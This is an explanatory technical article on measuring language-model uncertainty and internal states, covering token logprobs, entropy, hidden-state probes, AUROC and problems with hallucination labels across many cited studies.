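# Measuring the internal states of language models from token probabilities and hidden-state geometry

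## What a language model exposes while it generates

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers at each stage of its internal calculation and a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It usually discards these values, and the user normally sees only the text. Since about 2022, researchers have been saving them and training small classifiers on them, mostly to try to detect hallucinations, which are fluent passages that are false or unsupported by the document the model was given to work from.

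Token probabilities and hidden states are appealing partly because the model has already computed them by the time a token appears. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) estimates that one common alternative, generating several answers and measuring how far they disagree, takes five to ten times as much computation as generating once.

### How a model produces one token

Generation starts from a context: the user's prompt, followed by whatever the model has produced so far. The program cuts the context into tokens and swaps each token for a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. No layer starts from a blank sheet. Each one computes an update and adds it to what has arrived from below:

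$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \text{update}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the token's position and $l$ is the layer. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is a hidden state. The update at position $t$ uses only positions 1 to $t$, which matters when replaying finished text.

Above the last layer sits one more matrix. *OPRD* (2026), a paper on training one model to match another, sets out the standard template: the matrix maps the final hidden state to logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A score can be any real number, so a function called softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

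$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a four-token vocabulary has scores of 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 14, 4, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05.

The program now picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, the chosen token joins the context and the calculation runs again for the next position. The program can't revise a token once it is chosen, and this alone can cause errors. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that opens "Pluto is the smallest". Every word is a plausible continuation of the words before it, but few true sentences begin that way, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf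 planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest.

### Log-probability and entropy

The log-probability, or logprob, of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$\text{logprob}(v_t) = \ln p(v_t \mid v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})$$

A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logs turns the product into a sum. Each extra token lowers that sum or leaves it unchanged, whatever the sentence says, so a short false sentence can be more probable than a longer true one. In Azaria and Mitchell's measurements on OPT-6.7b, another open model from Meta, "Humans don't need water" was about 400,000 times more probable than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

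Entropy describes the whole distribution at one position, including the tokens that the program did not pick:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is about 10.8 nats.

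Distributions with the same top-token logprob can have different entropies. The toy distribution above and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both give the top token a probability of 0.7, but the second has higher entropy because it spreads the remaining probability more evenly. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes three starker cases, which are in the lower rows of this table with their values calculated in nats.

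| Distribution over next tokens | Logprob of a top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.36 | 0.87 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 on one token, the rest spread over 49,999 | −0.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 on one token, the rest spread over 1,000 | −1.90 | 6.29 |

The third and fourth rows, a near-certain choice and an even split between two tokens, have almost the same entropy, so only the logprob distinguishes them. The near-certain choice has slightly higher entropy because its long tail of very unlikely tokens alone contributes 0.69 nats.

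### Across tokens and across layers

Generating a response produces a grid of numbers, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. A researcher can follow a signal across positions or across layers.

A token trajectory is a series of logprobs or entropy values, one per position, from the first generated token to the last. Grünefeld and colleagues recorded such series while models worked through school mathematics problems. In one problem, Qwen 3 mistakenly read "how much more likely" as a ratio instead of a difference. The uncertainty signal jumped to about 2.4 times its local average at the token where the model committed to the ratio. The signal had many other peaks, and the largest fell at formatting boundaries such as the "Final Answer" heading.

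A layer path is the sequence of hidden states at a single position, from the first layer to the last. The model computes all of these states before it generates the next token, so a layer path doesn't show change over the course of the response. The volume of data is also much larger. One position in Llama 2 7B yields 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and a 200-token answer yields about 26 million, so researchers compress the data. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) takes every second layer, measures how much the hidden state changes from each selected layer to the next, and averages the result over all the tokens in the answer. Its detector also uses statistics of the token probabilities, so it combines signals across layers and across tokens.

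Methods differ in the access they require. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, separates black-box methods, which need only the text, from gray-box methods, which need token likelihoods. Some commercial APIs supply those likelihoods, often just for the chosen token and a handful of alternatives. This is enough to get the chosen token's exact logprob, but not the exact entropy of the distribution. Suppose an API shows only the top two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The entropy could be as low as 0.80 nats if the remaining 0.1 belongs to one token, or as high as 1.88 if it is spread evenly over all the others. Recording hidden states requires more access, and anyone outside the company that owns the model must have the weights and run the model themselves.

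### Hallucinations, probes and AUROC

Alansari and colleagues define hallucination as confident output that is factually incorrect or unsupported. This definition combines two tests. Azaria and Mitchell use the first, checking whether a sentence is true of the world. In RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark of close to 18,000 responses, annotators applied the second by marking passages that the supplied source does not support. A summary that adds a correct fact missing from the source article passes the first test but fails the second, so results on the two kinds of label are not interchangeable.

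A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and returns the probability of a label. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest version:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h)$$

Fitting the probe to labelled examples sets the weights $w$, one per entry of the hidden state, without changing the language model. The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden state can come from near the end of the answer or from a position before the answer begins, in which case the probe makes a forecast.

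Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer without one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two accurate ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hallucination scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold or whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk. The measured AUROC is also an estimate, with a margin of error that depends on the number of test examples.

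### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2022 and 2023 are the usual starting points, though their models are now several generations old. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models with an extra output that estimated, from the question alone, the probability of answering correctly. Their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics after training on trivia alone. Some of the signal probably came from question difficulty, because on questions that only one of two models could answer, each model's estimate was only about six percentage points higher for the questions it got right. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a small neural network to distinguish true from false sentences using the hidden state at the last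 token. Their dataset had 6,084 sentences on six topics. On topics absent from training, the classifier was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, accuracy dropped to 64% at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.76, and a higher cut-off brought accuracy back to 71%, so at least part of the drop came from a poorly chosen cut-off. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that classifiers trained only on affirmative statements, as this one was, fail on negated ones.

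### Live generation and replayed text

Most of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences came from tables of cities, companies and chemical elements, and the language model only processed them. This distinction between supplied text and a model's own output matters throughout the field. In live generation, a researcher records the signals while the model writes its own response. In replay, usually called teacher forcing, the researcher feeds a finished response through the model and records the signals along the way. Replay is convenient because a single pass covers every position and many models can process the same labelled texts.

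Replaying a response through the model that generated it reproduces the original hidden states, apart from rounding, because no position depends on later ones. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of hallucination in mixed Hindi and English, relies on this to collect every layer's hidden states, both just before the answer and at its end, in one pass over the prompt and the model's own answer. The replay has to use the same settings as the original run, though. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a probe's AUROC fall by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally fitted it at one numerical precision and ran it at another.

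When another model or a person wrote the text, the recorded numbers describe the model reading it, whose state may not resemble the writer's. The reader may give a probability of 0.05 to a token the writer gave 0.9, so the logprob is −3.0 instead of −0.11, and the recording doesn't show the discrepancy. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit marker separating tokens they generated from tokens someone else supplied. They also found that models of every size could more easily sort answers into right and wrong when the answers came from smaller models, so a detector may well have an easier task when tested on another model's mistakes.

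Probes tend to score lower on text the model wrote itself. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, then trained and tested the same kind of probe on the models' own answers to trivia questions. Average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.59, depending on the model and layer. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because they kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report a similar drop for their own probe, DRIFT. On the question-answering benchmark HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.96 with the benchmark's ready-made answers and 0.62 with answers generated live. They attribute most of the difference to clues in the wording of the ready-made answers.

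A benchmark classed as live generation may still contain responses that the measured model did not write. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class RAGTruth as live generation, and its responses were freely generated, but by six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat. The main model in their experiments is Llama-3.3-70B. Because the human labels apply to the original responses, Llama-3.3-70B is almost certainly reading those responses in this experiment rather than generating its own.

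Rathmayr and colleagues used an "observer" model that processes the source, the question and a response it did not write, without generating anything. A probe works from the observer's hidden states averaged over the response. Across four observers, the AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.879 to 0.894. The largest observer still reached 0.811 on the 450 test responses from GPT-4, whose weights are closed. A detector can evidently do well on replayed text without access to the state of the model that wrote it, which makes it useful for checking a closed model's answers. For the same reason, a high score on such text is not evidence about the writer's internal state. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run a probe on the writer's own hidden states, so their results don't show how much those states would add.

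## Choosing the state to measure and labelling examples of it

A probe learns to predict whatever its training labels mark. Suppose a researcher asks a model for hesitant answers, labels the resulting hidden states "uncertain" and trains a probe on them. The probe will detect hidden states produced by requests for hesitant answers, but the training doesn't test whether the model was uncertain in any other sense. A "cognitive state" therefore needs an operational definition, which is a rule that another researcher could apply to the same examples and get the same labels.

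### What a label allows one to say

The easiest way to label examples is by type of prompt. Recall questions get one label and requests for stories get another, so nobody has to read the answers. A classifier that separates the two shows that the model's hidden states differ between them. This is a weak result, because the prompts also differ in topic and wording, and different inputs almost always produce different hidden states.

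Labelling by behaviour takes more work, because the researcher has to record whether the model refused, answered wrongly or changed its answer when asked again. If a classifier trained on these labels works on new questions, the hidden states predict how this particular model behaves. They may do so only because they reflect something simpler, such as the difficulty of the question.

Labels can also come from outside facts. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, labelled sentences true or false regardless of how the model treated them. If a classifier can predict these labels from hidden states, then the states vary with truth across that dataset. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists other properties that would give the same labels, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". More data doesn't easily remove this ambiguity, because researchers can only label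 sentences whose truth is settled, and for those sentences truth and consensus mostly coincide.

### Kinds of hallucination

"Hallucination" is also a coarse label. It covers at least four kinds of failure that may differ inside the model: missing knowledge, errors made despite having the knowledge, contradictions of a document in the prompt, and faulty reasoning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

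Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated missing knowledge from error despite knowledge by asking each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the model as lacking the knowledge. If it appeared all six times, they altered the prompt, asked again and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. They dropped questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the ordinary prompt, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers.

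Across three models and four kinds of altered prompt, 4% to 24% of answers were wrong on questions whose answers the model knew. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most 3.2% of the errors where the model lacked the knowledge. A linear classifier on the hidden states distinguished correct answers, errors from lack of knowledge and errors despite knowledge with roughly 50% to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The labels don't transfer well between models. On questions that two models both knew, they shared only 10% to 36% of the errors that either made.

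Kim and colleagues instead reworded the questions and varied the instructions and decoding settings. If any of these changes produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. They put questions that the model never got right but sometimes answered with "I don't know" in a third group, which they don't count as hallucination. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations. After they added one instruction that invited the model to admit uncertainty, the figure was 4%. They therefore describe the labels as diagnostics, not intrinsic properties of a model.

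The way errors are grouped also affects how well a detector appears to perform. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average score, 0.61, to answers that expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. On a benchmark that treats all errors as one category, a detector can get credit for flagging answers in which the model has already said it is unsure.

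Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to label errors by their cause. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together, and the same association gives the right answer to a question about where he studied. For an obscure person, the model may have no association to draw on. To tell these cases apart, they blocked attention (the mechanism that carries information from earlier token positions to later ones) to the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error "associated" if the prediction changed by more than the average for correct answers.

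On Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability of the answer gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. The subject's fame may partly explain even the 0.93, since the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, which is measured without using the model, reached 0.87 on unassociated errors.

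These tests suit short factual questions. When a model contradicts a supplied document, the prompt already contains the right information, so testing what the model can recall without the document is little help in labelling the answer. The annotator has to compare the answer with the document. In a chain of reasoning, the annotator must also choose what unit to label, such as a single step or the whole chain, because one step can be wrong when many others are correct.

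### Sorting errors by repeated sampling

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether hidden states indicate the type of an error as well as its presence. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For each category, they trained a probe on the hidden states from a separate, greedily decoded answer to distinguish that category from all the others. The AUROCs below span four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

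| Category | Pattern over 30 samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer, at least 5 times each and at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

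The taxonomy covered 96% of the instruction-tuned Mistral's errors. The probes did well when the model's answers varied, which is also when entropy should be high, and poorly when it repeated the same mistake. Users would most want to catch repeated mistakes, since asking again doesn't reveal them.

The schemes can classify the same error differently. If a model answers "Chicago" 30 times out of 30 and rewording the question never corrects it, the answer is consistently incorrect for Orgad and colleagues and a confabulation for Kim and colleagues, whose term suggests missing knowledge. It could equally be an associated error in the sense of Cheang and colleagues, caused by a strong memory of the wrong kind. A detector's score on "confabulations" in one study is therefore weak evidence of its score on "ignorance" in another.

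### Styles of reasoning, and reasoning that recovers

Researchers have tried the same approach on states other than error. A forum post, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, describes a classifier for styles of reasoning in Llama 3.2 3B. Its features came from token probabilities, attention patterns, hidden states and the key–value cache, which stores the vectors that attention draws on while the model generates. The classifier was trained on prompt labels, meaning that each example was labelled with the style the author had told the model to use. In one run that did not control for format, the classifier identified the style 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it 91% of the time from the text alone, so most of the signal was visible in the text.

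The next run required ordinary paragraphs in all five styles (linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical) and tested the classifier on topics absent from training. Accuracy fell to about 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on word counts came within two points of that overall, but the two did well on different styles. On contrastive texts, where words like "however" help identify the style, word counts reached 95% and the internal features 60%. On Socratic texts, the internal features reached 65%, word counts 45% and Claude 28%. Claude classified only 18 Socratic texts, and with samples of about that size, a score of 65% has a standard error of around 11 points.

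The author also trained a small network to separate the styles, which reached 78% test accuracy with the internal features and 14% with word counts. The word-count result was below chance and 86 points below its training accuracy, so that network had memorised its training texts. Its failure is poor evidence that the words carry no signal, and a simpler word-count classifier had already reached about 68%.

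One commenter objected that a classifier trained to tell prompts of type X from prompts of type Y can't isolate anything independent of meaning. The author's best reply is a swap test, in which the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning and the user's message overrode it by asking for linear exposition. The classifier could not distinguish the resulting texts from ordinary linear ones, which counts against the idea that it was detecting the system prompt. But the texts themselves were linear, so the test doesn't show that the features track a process separate from the text.

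In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) labelled hidden states by their effect on the model's answer instead of by the prompt. They had a model reason step by step and saved its hidden states. Then they gave it the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the hidden state at the end of that prompt with a saved one. They labelled the saved state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Even a chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer can contain recovering states.

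On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Over 25 tasks, which included arithmetic, logic and film recommendation, linear probes predicted the label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA (range 0.71 to 0.92) and 0.80 for Qwen (range 0.52 to 0.93). No probe was tested on a chain it had trained on.

These labels have a clearer but narrower meaning than "reasoning well". The saved states come from late layers, where replacing a state largely determines the next token. In some recovering states, the model may therefore have been about to write the answer.

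### What counts as a state

Researchers disagree about whether results like these justify the word "state". On one view, a recurring internal pattern is a useful functional category if it helps predict or control what the model does. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, argue that models express recall, inference and guesswork with the same fluency, but that the hidden states behind them may differ measurably. A monitor could use those differences to slow or redirect generation. Their paper is conceptual, and they describe the signals as hypothesised and not fully validated.

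The best evidence for this view comes from studies of hallucination types. Simhi and colleagues' distinction predicts which errors an extra instruction will fix, even though the labels weren't defined by that result. Likewise, the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and 4% of confabulations, though the methods had access only to the original question. Categories that help engineers choose a remedy are useful whether or not they correspond to anything like beliefs.

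Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a stricter test, in which a representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Coherence requires that a sentence and its negation get opposite values and that a paraphrase gets the same value as the original. When they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even with some negations in the training data.

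Herrmann and Levinstein regard whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. A system trained only to predict text might do better by tracking what is true, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. But they argue that a successful probe doesn't answer the question.

The hardest condition to meet is that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an example in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors didn't affect the model's answer. Replacing them in the middle layers did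 change the answer, even though probes recovered little there. So a probe's failure doesn't prove that the model isn't using a representation. Researchers can test use directly by deleting the information a probe relies on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the study that introduced this test found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily correlate with how important the information is to the task.

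*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the input fixes every hidden state, so a probe can't find information that the input lacks. It can only show how the model has organised the information in the input. The paper therefore includes in its definition of a state a comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input.

Mehrafarin and Konstas come closest to showing that the model uses the pattern the probe detects. They took the hidden state at the end of the direct prompt and rotated it towards a direction built from that question's recovering and failed states. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Rotating towards the average failed state cut it to 9% and 16%. These directions clearly influence the answer, but building them required knowing the correct answer to the same question. A direction averaged over a whole task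 left accuracy roughly unchanged. The probe applies one set of weights to every question in a task, so the experiment doesn't establish that the pattern the probe detects drives the answer.

The functional standard seems sufficient for an alarm, provided that the detector works on new data. Claiming that a model "knew" its answer was false also requires evidence that the model uses the information the detector picks up, which an AUROC cannot provide.

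### Where labels come from and what their errors do

All of this assumes that the labels are right. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers from three models as factually correct or not, then compared those labels with the ones automatic methods gave. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The table gives the range of kappa across the three answering models, except for the second human annotator, who labelled 300 of the answers.

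| Source of labels | Kappa | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 0.81 | – |
| Word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) | 0.35–0.47 | Misses hallucinations |
| Model that tests whether the reference entails the answer | 0.03–0.05 | False alarms |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support in the reference | 0.02–0.31 | False alarms |
| GPT-5.4, asked about factual correctness | 0.62–0.78 | Mixed |
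| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about support in the reference | 0.69–0.74 | More false alarms than misses |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about factual correctness | 0.71–0.76 | Mixed |

Most of the labelling errors come from correct answers that include more detail than the reference, such as "Hartford, on the Connecticut River" where the reference has only "Hartford". Changing the question given to GPT-5.4 largely fixed this. The cut-off for word overlap is also a problem. Earlier detection studies counted an answer as correct above an overlap of 0.3 or 0.5, but the cut-offs that best matched the human labels here were between 0.03 and 0.07.

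The choice of labels can change which detector appears to work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored existing detectors using labels from a model judge, which agreed with human opinion more closely than the original ROUGE labels did. The score of one detector, eRank, fell by 30.6% in one comparison and 36.4% in another. For Mistral, the correlation between the detectors' old and new AUROCs was only 0.55.

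Human labels also contain mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) sent disputed items from two summarisation datasets back to human adjudicators, who chose "hallucination" in 83% and 73% of the conflicts. The model judges' accuracy rose under the revised labels. The adjudicators did not review items where the label and both models agreed, so any errors shared by all three would remain.

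The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Suppose that a test set has equal numbers of hallucinated and accurate answers, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each group flips, regardless of the detector's score. If the true AUROC is $A$, the measured one is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5)$$

With 15% of labels flipped, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.78, and a perfect one scores 0.85.

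Real labelling errors are rarely random, and they can raise a score. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5-mini as a judge against 1,853 human-labelled answers. The two agreed on 95.3%, but the judge marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A probe trained on the judge's labels could learn to flag hedging, and would then score higher on any test set that the same judge had labelled. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar bias when 15% of test labels were wrong. Labels made by a language model overstated the performance of detectors based on language models, while randomly flipped labels understated it.

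## Measuring uncertainty from token probabilities

Labelled responses can be used to test a detector. The detector that needs the least computation is a single number per response, calculated from the token probabilities. Most such numbers would stay the same if the probabilities within a response were shuffled, so they lose any information in a trend or an early spike.

### Averages and extremes

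Suppose a model answers three questions in five tokens each. The first answer is correct and could be phrased well in several ways. Its tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, and at each of the first two positions, three other suitable words have 0.2 each. The second answer is a stock phrase ending in a guessed year. Its tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2, and four other years also have 0.2 each. The third answer repeats a popular misconception, and its tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97. At all other positions across the three answers, a single alternative has the remaining probability.

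In the formulas below, $\ell_t$ is the logprob of the token chosen at position $t$, $p_t$ is its probability, $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities there.

| Measure | Formula | Correct answer | Guessed year | Misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logprob | $\bar\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ell_t$ | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Perplexity | $e^{-\bar\ell}$ | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
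| Minimum token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Smallest margin | $\min_t \big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H_t$ | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maximum entropy (nats) | $\max_t H_t$ | 1.33 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Mean logprob and perplexity are the same measure on different scales, so they rank responses identically and have the same AUROC. In this example, both of them and mean entropy score the correct answer as riskier than the guess, because they count uncertainty about wording as much as uncertainty about facts. Averaging also makes a single uncertain token harder to detect in a long response. If the guessed year appeared in a 100-token response whose other tokens all had a logprob of −0.03, it would lower the mean only to about −0.05.

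The minimum probability and the maximum entropy rank the guess ahead of the correct answer, but each depends on a single token, and a longer response is more likely to contain an odd one. The margin depends only on the two highest probabilities. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) both have a margin of 0.2, though the second distribution has nearly twice the entropy.

The misconception has the lowest uncertainty of the answers on every measure. A model that has learned a false claim from its training text can give it as much probability as a true one, and computing a different measure from the same probabilities won't correct this.

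A classifier can combine several of these statistics. Eliseev and Maksimova (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, used the mean, median, minimum, maximum and spread of the logprobs, along with the share of tokens below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). Together with features of the text, these gave an AUROC of 0.88 on responses from Mistral 7B. That figure is probably higher than it would be on ordinary traffic, because the dataset over-represents the extremes of the signal. To shrink the dataset, they calculated a risk score from the same logprobs and kept the highest-, lowest- and median-scoring responses to each prompt, plus one generated at zero temperature.

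### When only the top tokens are available

An API that returns the chosen token and a few of the likeliest alternatives supplies everything these measures need except the exact entropy. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, give 20 as the most that OpenAI's API returned at the time. They estimate the entropy from the top $K$ probabilities alone and average it over the response, which they call the Entropy Production Rate (EPR):

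$$\tilde H_t = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t^{(k)} \ln p_t^{(k)}, \qquad \text{EPR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde H_t$$

They use base-2 logarithms, which changes the scale but not the ranking. If the $M$ tokens outside the top $K$ have total probability $Q$, the missing entropy is at most $Q \ln (M/Q)$. On 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral Small 24B, the median $Q$ was below 0.0001 at $K = 10$. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the missing entropy at a typical position is therefore at most 0.002 nats.

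In untypical cases, truncation can make a model that spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens look more certain than one choosing between two. The earlier example, with 0.15 on one token and the rest spread over 1,000 others, has an entropy of 6.29 nats. Its top 20 probabilities give an estimate of only 0.40, lower than the 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. Rescaling the 20 probabilities to add up to 1 raises the estimate to 0.61, which is still too low.

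The learned version, WEPR, lets the data decide how much each rank matters. Let $s_{k,t} = -p_t^{(k)} \ln p_t^{(k)}$ be the contribution of the token ranked $k$ at position $t$. For each rank, the method takes the average contribution over the response, $\bar s_k$, and the largest one, so that a single spike isn't averaged away:

$$\text{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k \bar s_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k \max_t s_{k,t}$$

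Logistic regression on labelled answers sets the weights (31 when $K = 15$). Moslonka and colleagues trained them on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and tested four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The table compares the results with those of SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether an answer is consistent with ten others the model generates for the same question.

| Test | EPR | WEPR | SelfCheckGPT |
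|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held-out questions | 0.746–0.814 | 0.820–0.858 | 0.701–0.811 |
| WebQuestions | 0.625–0.682 | 0.648–0.732 | 0.593–0.662 |
| Financial report, pages missing | 0.731–0.910 | 0.818–0.936 | 0.642–0.797 |

Scoring a response took about 80 microseconds, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT. For several models the gains levelled off at a $K$ of 8 to 10, so a limit of 20 may matter little in practice. The third row, which looks the most impressive, is for a different task. It uses 50 questions about one 81-page report, and the task was to detect whether the model had received the relevant pages, not whether its answer was false.

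The drop on WebQuestions affects both plain EPR and WEPR. Plain EPR has no trained weights, so overfitting to TriviaQA can't fully explain the drop. Moslonka and colleagues also report false alarms when the model is uncertain about style, especially near the start of a response. The first column of the worked example shows this failure.

### Testing the whole distribution of entropies

Two responses can have the same mean token entropy but different entropy distributions, for example if one has more tokens with entropy near zero. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) detect hallucinations with a hypothesis test on all of a response's token entropies. They pool the token entropies from responses labelled as free of hallucination and calculate $F_0(h)$, the fraction at or below $h$. The null hypothesis is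 that the entropies of a new response come from this reference distribution. If the test rejects it, they flag the response.

The standard way to compare two distributions is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Villani and colleagues applied it to tokens pooled from many responses and found a significant difference between hallucinated and faithful text in 72 of 80 combinations of model and dataset. After they removed the difference in means, all 80 were significant. The shape of the distribution therefore carries information, but not much, since the median gap was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of that size can be significant across thousands of pooled tokens, but a single response has far fewer. When applied to individual responses, the test had a median AUROC of only 0.555.

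They therefore replaced it with the Calibrated Entropy Score, which looks up the response's mean and maximum entropy in the reference distribution and takes the geometric mean of the two results:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar H)\, F_0(H_{\max})}$$

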